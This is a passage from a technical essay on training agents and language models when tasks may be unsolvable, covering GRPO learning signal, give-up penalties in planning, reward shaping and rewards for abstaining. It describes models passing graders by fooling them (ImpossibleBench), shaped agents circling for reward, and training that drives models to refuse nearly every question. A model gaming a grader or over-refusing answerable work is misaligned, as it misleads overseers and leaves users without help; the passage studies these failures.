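For a language model, a level consists of a prompt and a grader that marks the answers. Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function. The model answers each prompt G times, and each answer gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation in the group + a tiny constant).

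Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer is 0.875 above the average and each wrong one is 0.125 below it. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Sampling those eight answers wastes computation, but it doesn't teach the model to give up, which is what the lava goals taught the agents in Lava World.

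*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0 for all 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. The developers now check before a run that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures.

A group of G attempts provides no learning signal if all of them succeed or all of them fail. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 2, the probability of a mixed group is therefore 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability. Larger groups help with hard prompts. At p = 2%, a group of eight attempts is mixed 15% of the time and a group of 64 is mixed 73% of the time. If p is 0, a larger group doesn't help because every attempt fails.

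Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) proved in *LILO* that, under some assumptions, the expected improvement from one update has an upper bound proportional to p(1 − p). The bound applies to several training algorithms but not to standard GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on p. They then took four times as many questions as they needed, had the model try each one eight times, and trained on the quarter with the highest learnability. This matched the best result from ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, depending on the algorithm and dataset. Final accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, with the smallest gain for GRPO.

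### Discarding, retrying and giving hints

The usual response to all-failed groups is to filter them out. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full, discarding those whose answers are all right or all wrong. Training then reached the same performance sooner. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) instead refills the batch with extra copies of the remaining prompts that have the highest pass rates, which gives easy prompts more weight in training. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes prompts that the model gets right more than 80% of the time but lets those it always fails return later. This difference in treatment seems right, because repeated success is good evidence that the model has mastered a prompt, while repeated failure is poor evidence that the prompt is impossible.

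Filtering still uses a full group of attempts on every prompt it rejects. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids some of these attempts by predicting from a prompt's history whether it is likely to be useful.

A larger drawback is that filtering can throw away many solvable problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave a small model 32 attempts at each of the 17,000 maths problems in a standard set, and it solved fewer than half of them even once. The problems come with answers, so most of the unsolved ones are presumably solvable. Some looked hard only because the length limit cut the model off.

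Retrying hard prompts recovers some of them but takes a lot of compute. *EFRame* (2025) gives these prompts extra attempts and then discards over 95% of the resulting answers. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) learns from the failures, using a teacher with access to what they revealed. In one group of eight attempts, for example, four reached the length limit without running any code. If a task is impossible, however, methods that learn from failures alone still change the model, even though there is no correct answer for it to move towards.

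Hints have worked better. Qu and colleagues added the opening of a correct solution to the prompt, so that the model sometimes finished the problem and earned a reward. They mixed these prompts with the originals, and the skill carried over to problems without hints. The model solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. Rewarding more varied wording did not help, and neither did rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the hint to the model's ability. Hints can also test the task itself. If the model fails even when given nearly the whole solution, the grader may be faulty.

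Researchers disagree about whether adding easier problems helps a model learn hard ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a path-finding task that their model could not solve at first. More detailed rewards and incentives for diversity failed, but the model eventually solved the task after they added easier examples. Qu and colleagues found that mixing easy maths problems with hard ones sped up early progress but left fewer hard problems solved than training on hard ones alone, because the model kept improving at what it could already do. The effect may depend on how closely the easy problems resemble the hard ones. In a test with only two problems, a related easy problem slowed learning of the hard one, but less than an unrelated easy problem did.

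### How makers of training tasks check solvability

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a true pass rate of 2% on a task would fail all 64 attempts about a quarter of the time. One founder avoids tasks with a pass rate of 0%, because they may be infeasible, unless a second person has solved them without seeing the answer. Another interviewee would include some 0% tasks on purpose, since they can become learnable as the model improves. Developers may drop a task when its pass rate reaches around 70% and move on to harder ones.

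Mistakes are expensive because most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and one company estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task.

Many tasks come with a reference solution or a set of tests. Running the reference solution through the grader shows that a passing answer exists, but whoever wrote the solution may have known something that the prompt leaves out. If a person with the same tools as the model can solve the task from the prompt alone, the prompt isn't missing anything needed to pass.

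A pass rate above zero can also be misleading, because the model may have passed by fooling the grader. A developer who looked only at GPT-5's pass rates would have accepted many of the contradictory tasks in *ImpossibleBench* as solvable. Someone also has to check how the model passed.

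## The price of failure and the option to give up

An agent that doesn't know whether its level is solvable must still decide how long to keep trying, and the best choice depends on the penalty for failure. Unlike FARR's penalty on the adversary, a penalty on the agent changes which actions are worth taking. The agent gives up on tasks it could do if the penalty is too low, and accepts almost any other loss for a slightly better chance of success if it is too high.

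### When expected cost stops ranking policies

The theory comes from planning, where a program computes a policy from a known model of the world instead of learning by trial and error. The standard formulation is the stochastic shortest path problem. Each action has a cost and leads to a random next state, and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. This formulation assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.

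Dead ends break this assumption. An agent in a dead end keeps accumulating action costs and never reaches the goal, so its total cost is infinite. If every policy has some chance of entering a dead end, however small, then every policy has an infinite expected cost, and a policy that fails 1% of the time gets the same score as one that fails 99% of the time.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, set out three models for such problems:

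| Dead ends | Price of failure | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable from the start | infinite | the cheapest policy that always reaches the goal |
| Unavoidable | a finite penalty D | the policy with the lowest expected cost, counting D |
| Unavoidable | infinite | the cheapest of the policies most likely to reach the goal |

Expected cost still works as an objective when dead ends are avoidable, because at least one policy has a finite cost. But value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated cost of every state, never converges, because its estimates for the dead ends grow forever. Search methods that work outward from the starting state can still work, since they soon drop a dead end from the plan as its estimated cost rises.

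### A paradox and its repair

An obvious way to use a finite penalty is to end the episode when the agent enters a dead end and charge it D. But the planner doesn't know in advance which states are dead ends. The rule can also make a state with some hope cost more than a hopeless one. Kolobov and colleagues imagine a state with a single action, which costs ε(D + 1). It leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is

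ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the action costs 10.1 and the penalty adds 90 on average, for a total of 100.1. A dead end costs only 100, so the agent would prefer a dead end to a state with a 10% chance of success. Raising D would fix this if the action still cost 10.1, but for any D, a high enough action cost creates the same problem.

Kolobov and colleagues' repair is to let the agent stop anywhere. Once the expected cost of going on reaches D, the agent pays D and the episode ends. Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) the cost of action a, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that the action leads to state s′. J is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

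J(s) = min{ D, min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ] }.

The inner minimum is the cost of the best action plus the average cost of what follows. The outer minimum takes the smaller of this and D, the cost of stopping. Without the cap of D, this is the ordinary Bellman equation used in value iteration. The cap makes a dead end's estimated cost rise to D and stay there, so no one has to identify the dead ends in advance.

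The cap has the same effect as adding to every state a "give up" action that incurs a penalty of D and leads straight to the goal. The agent can then reach the goal with certainty from any state, if only by giving up. This makes the problem an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which the usual algorithms solve.

Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar cap to agents that have to learn the transition probabilities. Their agent can return to the start at any time for a fixed reset cost, and it caps its cost estimates at that amount. Its average excess cost over the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K episodes. The reset cost must be at least the best policy's expected cost from the start, so the task must be solvable from there. The agent must still complete the task after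 a reset, whereas giving up ends it.

The same algorithm limits how long an agent persists with a plan. At the start of episode k, it computes a time limit for the plan. If the agent's optimistic model of the world is right, the probability of exceeding that limit is at most 1/√k. An agent that exceeds it drops the plan and switches to one chosen only to finish quickly, regardless of costs.

### Jet, airline or staying at home

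Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the finite penalty with a traveller who has an expensive ticket to a concert in another city but doesn't remember it until the day of the concert. A private jet will almost certainly get the traveller there in time. A commercial flight is much cheaper, but the traveller may miss the connection and therefore the concert.

They give no figures, so suppose that the jet costs 5,000 and always arrives, while the airline costs 400 and fails 30% of the time. If the concert is worth D to the traveller, the average cost is D for staying at home, 400 + 0.3D for the airline, and 5,000 for the jet.

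| D | Stay at home | Airline | Jet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 490 | 5,000 | stay at home |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 5,000 | airline |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,400 | 5,000 | airline |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 6,400 | 5,000 | jet |

The airline is better than staying at home when D exceeds 400 ÷ 0.7, or about 571, which is the airline's cost per successful trip. The jet is better than the airline when D exceeds 4,600 ÷ 0.3, or about 15,333, which is the jet's extra cost for each missed concert it prevents. In general, a single attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability p is better than giving up when D exceeds c ÷ p.

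An agent can use similar arithmetic to decide when to stop searching. Kolobov and colleagues assume that the agent sees the state, so when the goal is hidden, the agent's probabilities for the goal's position have to replace the state. In the T-maze, suppose each move carries a penalty of 1 and the goal is equally likely to be in the left arm, the right arm or the sealed cell. Searching both arms takes 6⅔ moves on average and fails a third of the time, so it is better than giving up at once if D is above 10. If the first arm is empty, the other arm has a 50% chance of holding the goal and is four moves away, so the agent should continue if D is above 8. If both arms are empty, it should stop immediately. With D = 11, the best policy is therefore to search both arms and not pace the corridor afterwards.

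### When failure has an infinite price

For some failures, no finite penalty seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end means a climber dies. Their third model ranks policies first by the probability of reaching the goal. It breaks ties by cost, counting only successful attempts.

The calculation has two stages. The planner first finds P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state, and keeps only the actions that achieve it. It then removes the dead ends and replaces each transition probability with

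T(s′ | s, a) × P\*(s′) ÷ P\*(s),

which is the probability of that transition given that the agent eventually succeeds. What remains is an ordinary shortest path problem, and its solution is the cheapest of the safest policies.

Under this rule, any gain in the probability of success outweighs any cost. The traveller would take the jet even if it cost five million and failed 29.9% of the time. On an unsolvable level, all policies rank equally under the rule, so the agent has no reason to stop early.

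Kolobov and colleagues proved that a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the same optimal policies as an infinite one. In the travel example, any D above 15,333 is large enough. With a smaller penalty, D may not determine how often the agent fails. In another of their examples, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a safe one costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may choose either.

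They know of no principled way to choose the penalty D, but think a suitable value is usually easy to guess. On 21 benchmark planning problems, D = 500 gave a policy that was also optimal for an infinite penalty, and finding it was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite version directly. Raising D to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of 1.5 at most, but this depended on software that recognised most dead ends at once. Without it, running times rose by orders of magnitude, since the estimated cost of a dead end may have to climb to D one step at a time. Learning agents seldom have such a detector, so an enormous penalty is probably a worse choice for them.

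Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that the link between D and the failure rate is unclear, and that putting the probability of success first can make a policy too cautious. Otsubo instead sets a maximum failure probability and looks for the lowest-cost policy within that limit. If the traveller accepts a 10% risk of missing the concert, the cheapest plan is to choose at random, taking the airline with probability one third and the jet otherwise. This costs about 3,467 on average, including the fares of failed trips. Otsubo's optimal policies are likewise probability distributions over fixed policies. A designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable failure rate than a price for failure, but on some levels no policy can meet the chosen rate.

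### Step costs, deadlines and discounting

Many environments penalize persistence without an explicit D, most simply through a penalty for each step. Suppose giving up carries a penalty of 100 and a further search has a 20% chance of success. By the c ÷ p rule, the search is worth up to 20 steps if the penalty is 1 per step, but only 10 if it is 2. If the environment has no give-up action, the agent may find a substitute, as the Lava World agents did by jumping into the lava for 15 points.

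Tarbouriech and colleagues show that even adding the same amount to every step's penalty can change which policy is best. Suppose one route to the goal has two steps with a penalty of 5 each, and another has six steps with a penalty of 1 each. The longer route is better, with a total penalty of 6 against 10. Adding 2 to every step raises the longer route's total to 18 and the shorter route's to 14, so the shorter route is now better. If every episode had the same number of steps, the addition would not change which policy is best.

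Deadlines and discounting limit the total penalty for reaching a dead end. With a penalty of 1 per step, an agent that is stuck forever accumulates an infinite total. The total is at most 200 if the episode ends after 200 steps. With a discount factor of γ, it is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. The next table compares a safe route of 300 steps with a shortcut that takes 10 steps but leads to a dead end half the time.

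| Setting | Cost of never arriving | Safe route | Shortcut | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, no discount | infinite | 300 | infinite | safe route |
| Deadline of 200 steps | 200 | 200 | 105 | shortcut |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 95 | 55 | shortcut |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 259 | 505 | safe route |

A designer who chose γ = 0.99 only because it is a common default would therefore make it worthwhile for the agent to fail half the time. Tarbouriech and colleagues avoid discounting because it weakens the incentive to reach the goal at all. They also warn against minimising the average cost per step. If waiting costs 1 per step and finishing costs 3, an agent that minimises this average may wait forever.

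### Why potential-based shaping cannot change the price

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can make failure more rewarding than success. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the bicycle gains 2 points on each step forward and loses only 1 on each step back, so it can collect more by circling forever than by arriving. Researchers saw similar behaviour in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. It rode in circles around its starting point because they had rewarded it for approaching the goal without penalising it for moving away.

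Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and γ is 1, a step forward earns 3 and a step back loses 3, so a full circle earns nothing extra. Over an episode of N steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to

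γ^N × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent's actions don't affect the first state, so if the potential of the last state is 0, every policy receives the same extra amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

It is easy to overlook that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, including where it runs out of time. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent with two exits. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent takes the exit whose original reward is 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement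 Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

A plain penalty for failure depends on how the episode ends, and nothing later cancels it. For the traveller with D = 1,000, the airline is best, at an expected cost of 700. If a designer adds a penalty of 1,000 for missed connections but not for staying at home, the airline's expected cost rises to 400 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 1,000, the same as staying at home. Any larger penalty would keep the traveller at home despite a 70% chance of success. The opposite mistake is to penalize a failed attempt less than giving up. If a missed connection costs 500 and staying at home costs 1,000, the traveller should buy the airline ticket even when certain to miss the connection, because the total is only 900. Rewards for language models that decline to answer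 involve the same comparison between failing and giving up.

Suppose the designer instead gives the missed connection a potential of −1,000. The traveller loses 1,000 points on missing the connection and gets them back when the trip ends. The airline still costs 700 and remains the best choice. Potential-based shaping can therefore help an agent learn sooner which actions lead to failure, but it can't make the agent more or less willing to give up. To change that, the designer has to change the penalty for failure itself.

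The ideal potential is the best return available from each state. In the finite-penalty model this is −D for a dead end, so the agent would be penalized on entering it instead of when the episode ends. In practice the designer has to estimate the potential, and may improve the estimate during training. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the guarantee still holds if each step subtracts the old estimate for the state it leaves and adds the new estimate for the state it enters. The guarantee doesn't automatically cover programs that store old experience and recalculate the extra rewards later. Bahrpeyma also notes that there is much less theory about whether shaping makes a task easier to learn.

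### Constraints that cannot all be met

Instead of pricing a bad outcome, a designer can set a limit on it, for example by asking for the highest return with expected damage of at most d. Training programs often turn the limit back into a price. The agent maximises

return − λ × (damage − d),

and the program raises λ while the damage is above the limit and lowers it when the damage is below. This works if some policy can meet the limit. But if the limit is 3 and the best policy still causes damage of 5, the excess never falls below 2 and λ rises forever.

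*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that λ is infinite when no policy satisfies the constraints. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives every state its own λ and proves that it grows without bound in any state where no policy can meet the limit. As λ grows, the return matters less, so the agent loses its reason to do the task. A designer who sees λ keep rising may at least be able to tell that the limit is impossible to meet.

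An agent's decision to give up does not prove that a task is infeasible, and neither does a solve rate of 0, because the agent may only be badly trained. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore distinguishes between whether any policy can respect a limit when starting from a given state and whether the current policy does.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the agent a different objective in states where the limit is out of reach. Let h(s) measure how far state s breaks the limit, with 0 or less meaning that it doesn't. The value

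V(s) = min over policies of the largest h on the path from s

is the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve. If V(s) is at most 0, the agent maximises its return within the limit. Otherwise it ignores the return and keeps future violations as small as possible. Suppose h is the distance in metres by which a car enters a forbidden zone. A car that can still stop 2 metres short of the zone may carry on with its trip, while one that will enter it by at least 3 metres should brake to keep the figure at 3. Under the infinite-penalty model, by contrast, all policies are equal once the agent is in a dead end. Violations come in sizes, so the agent still has something to gain.

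*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) deals with agents that copy demonstrations under strict constraints. Safety rules can conflict with other design requirements, and the paper suggests this may be more common when a program learns the constraints from data. Its method steers the policy towards the closest problem that has a solution. In the damage example, this would mean treating the limit as 5 instead of 3, then copying the demonstrations as well as that allows. The evidence so far comes from a toy driving example. Relaxing a limit seems reasonable if the designer set it slightly too tight. If the limit was strict, the designer would probably rather have the agent stop and report the conflict than decide how far to exceed it.

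## Rewarding language models for declining or asking

A language model can abandon any task by writing "I don't know", but the most common training reward gives it no reason to. That reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, while declining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining is never the best response under any grader that awards only 0 or 1 and gives 0 for declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way.

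### A penalty for wrong answers

If a wrong answer loses k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above 0 when

p > k ÷ (1 + k).

To get the highest score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 50% when k = 1, 75% when k = 3 and 90% when k = 9. Paying the model to decline has the same effect. For any three rewards, the threshold is

(declining − wrong) ÷ (correct − wrong),

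so 0.75 points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer also give a threshold of 75%. The give-up penalty in planning works in the opposite direction, because it makes stopping expensive.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the confidence threshold in a test's instructions. If models should answer only when their confidence exceeds t, a mistake would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Language models of 2025 mostly ignored such instructions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure, but the models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With that penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time and never declines averages −9.1 points per question, while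 one that declines every question averages 0.

Training with the penalty worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues gave a small model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. With k = 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. They then trained a larger model on competition maths:

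| Training penalty k | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one percentage point. A penalty of 10 lowered that share by about 26 points, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are very harmful. If each mistake scores −10, the model trained with k = 10 averages 0.35 per question and the one trained with k = 0 averages −0.25.

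A single model trained with varying values of k, each stated in the prompt, would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty, but it adjusted less. The share of problems it declined changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of k, compared with 34 for separately trained models. Separate models can also be used in sequence, with a program querying the most cautious one first and passing the question to a less cautious one whenever it declines. On the maths problems, this gave 90.0% correct answers with 1.58 queries on average, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the k = 0 model gave 91.1%.

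### The hallucination tax

Under a penalty on wrong answers, an unanswerable question is one the model has no chance of answering correctly (p = 0). A designer who knows which training questions are unanswerable can also reward the model for refusing them. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested this after measuring how ordinary training affects refusals.

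"The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning" trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. None of the models refused often before training, and they refused even less afterwards. On unanswerable word problems, for example, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The "tax" in the title is this loss of refusals, which leaves the model giving confident, made-up answers.

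To make unanswerable training problems, Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, alter solvable ones. It might delete a number that the solution needs, make a condition vague or introduce a contradiction. They replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and used this reward:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable problem | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable problem | – | 0 | 1 |

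Refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions rose sharply for three of the four models. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for training with the altered problems:

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
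| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

The smallest model needed more examples and refused about 90% of the time once 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on answerable problems, averaged over five tests, fell by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, came on a test with only 40 questions.

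Shi and colleagues' factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%. Their tests with answerable questions were nearly all maths. They take the high refusal rates on the factual test as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the results don't show whether the models still answer the factual questions they could get right.

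### When refusing pays under that reward

Let q be the model's belief that a problem is unanswerable, and p its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing earns 1 with probability q. Answering earns 1 only if the problem is answerable and the model solves it, which has probability (1 − q)p. Refusing is therefore better when q > (1 − q)p, or

q > p ÷ (1 + p).

A model that is certain to solve any answerable problem should refuse only if it thinks the problem is more likely unanswerable than not. If the model has only a 10% chance of solving the problem when it is answerable, it should refuse even if it thinks there is just a 9.1% chance that the problem is unanswerable. A wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal both earn 0, so the reward encourages refusals on problems that are merely hard.

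The same condition can be written as p < q ÷ (1 − q), which shows how the training mixture matters. For a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, q is simply the share of unanswerable ones:

| Share of unanswerable problems | Refuse if the chance of solving is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

With an even mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems, a model that couldn't tell them apart would refuse everything. The trained models kept most of their accuracy, so they must have learned to distinguish many of the problems. Still, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Some of the loss may also come from faulty labels. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% had not become properly unanswerable. Some of these were still solvable, and rewarding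 a model for refusing them trains it to refuse problems it should solve.

### Over-refusal

Three-way rewards need no labels for unanswerable questions, but they can make a model decline far too often. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem when training a Llama model that could consult retrieved documents, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% and wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Training that treated declining as a failure produced more correct answers (52.2%), but also more wrong ones (47.7%).

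With the same three rewards and no documents, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, got a much more cautious model. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of factual questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that allows declining | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
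| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

They trace the problem to how GRPO compares the answers in a group. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and refusals but no correct answer. The refusals have the highest reward in such a group, so training makes the model decline more before it has learned to answer better. Once all the answers in a group are refusals, every advantage is 0 and learning stops. In one run with small batches, the model ended up declining every question.

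In KARL, declining earns 1 if no other answer in the group is correct and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any is. At first, half of the training questions use a plain reward for correct answers, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to decline.

This rule also sets a threshold for answering, which depends on the number of samples. Suppose seven of the eight samples in a group attempt an answer, and each answer is correct with probability p. If the eighth sample declines, it earns 1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise. If it answers, it earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Answering is better when p > (1 − p)^7, which is true when p is above about 20%. With 16 samples, the threshold would be about 13%, and the rule can't produce a threshold of 75% for a designer who wants one.

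Whether 83% is too many refusals depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At the training penalty of 1, the model that declined 83% of the questions averages 0.068 points per question, and the KARL model averages 0.021. The KARL model scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.75. For the Llama model in the same study, KARL scores higher up to a penalty of 1.5.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also adjusts the reward for each question. It estimates p from an earlier version of the model and sets the reward for declining at about 1 − p, so answering is better when p is above 50%. A correction lowers the reward for declining if the model starts to decline too much. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, use a fixed reward for declining and find that its size directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

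*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) awards a full point for expressing uncertainty, the same as for a correct answer. This raises the confidence threshold for answering to 100%, so declining is always at least as good as answering. The method relies on a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour. With a moderate KL penalty, the model kept its overall accuracy and mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% in one test and from 49.4% to 60.9% in another.

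### Why the drift towards refusal can be hard to reverse

A KL penalty doesn't always prevent over-refusal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that first decides whether to answer, with probability a. The strength of each update to that decision is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but about 0.001 when a is 0.001. The KL penalty's pull back towards the original model contains the same factor, so both the reward signal and the pull disappear as a approaches 0.

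In one of their simulations, the model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With k = 4.5, answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but the model has a general tendency to answer that affects both kinds, and the large losses on hard questions reduce it. Soon the model hardly answers at all, so it rarely collects the rewards on easy questions that would correct this. The average reward still rises from about −1.5 towards 0, so a developer watching that number would see steady improvement.

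The same thing happened when Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia. They tracked 500 questions that it still got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering them fell from 1 to below 0.01. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, and recovered only after more than 6,000.

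For this to happen, answering everything must lose points on average. Mohamadi and colleagues' results on logic puzzles fit this condition fairly well. A model that answers every puzzle and gets 85% right would average 0.10 points with k = 5, −0.65 with k = 10 and −2.15 with k = 20. The model trained with k = 10 went through a phase of declining 97% of the easy puzzles before it recovered, and the one trained with k = 20 ended up declining everything. But the condition isn't sufficient. On competition maths, the model trained with k = 10 declined only about a third of the problems, even though answering everything would also have lost points.

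GRPO can also change the threshold. Suppose the model attempts the question in one of a group's G responses and declines in the rest. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is proportional to the size of the attempt's reward, so the size cancels out. The attempt gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When attempts are this rare, training encourages answering whenever p is above 50%, regardless of k. Discarding groups with identical rewards, as *DAPO* does, doesn't help, because groups with one attempt have differing rewards and are kept.

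Che and colleagues therefore recommend that the model always answer during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where α is a weight above 1. The squared term makes it best to report the true chance of being right, and the program applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers with low confidence. Without αY, the model could gain by answering badly on purpose. An honest report of a 30% chance earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 earns 1.

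In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered after thresholding from 47% to about 80%, and also raised accuracy. A separate small network estimated the model's confidence from its internal state, so they haven't shown that a model can learn to state its confidence in words. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their three-way reward with a similar method that uses stated confidence. The three-way reward did better when mistakes were penalized and equally well when they weren't.

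### A stop action during reasoning

It may become clear that a model is stuck only when it is halfway through a solution. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model stop at any point by adding a stop action to the words it can produce. Stopping earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, while a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The rule is to stop as soon as the chance of a correct final answer, given everything written so far, falls below r. By the general formula for thresholds, r = 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 for wrong answers.

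To estimate V, Davidov and colleagues collected finished solutions and trained a small network to predict, from the model's internal state at each word, whether the final answer would be correct. They did not retrain the language model, and the network adds almost no computation.

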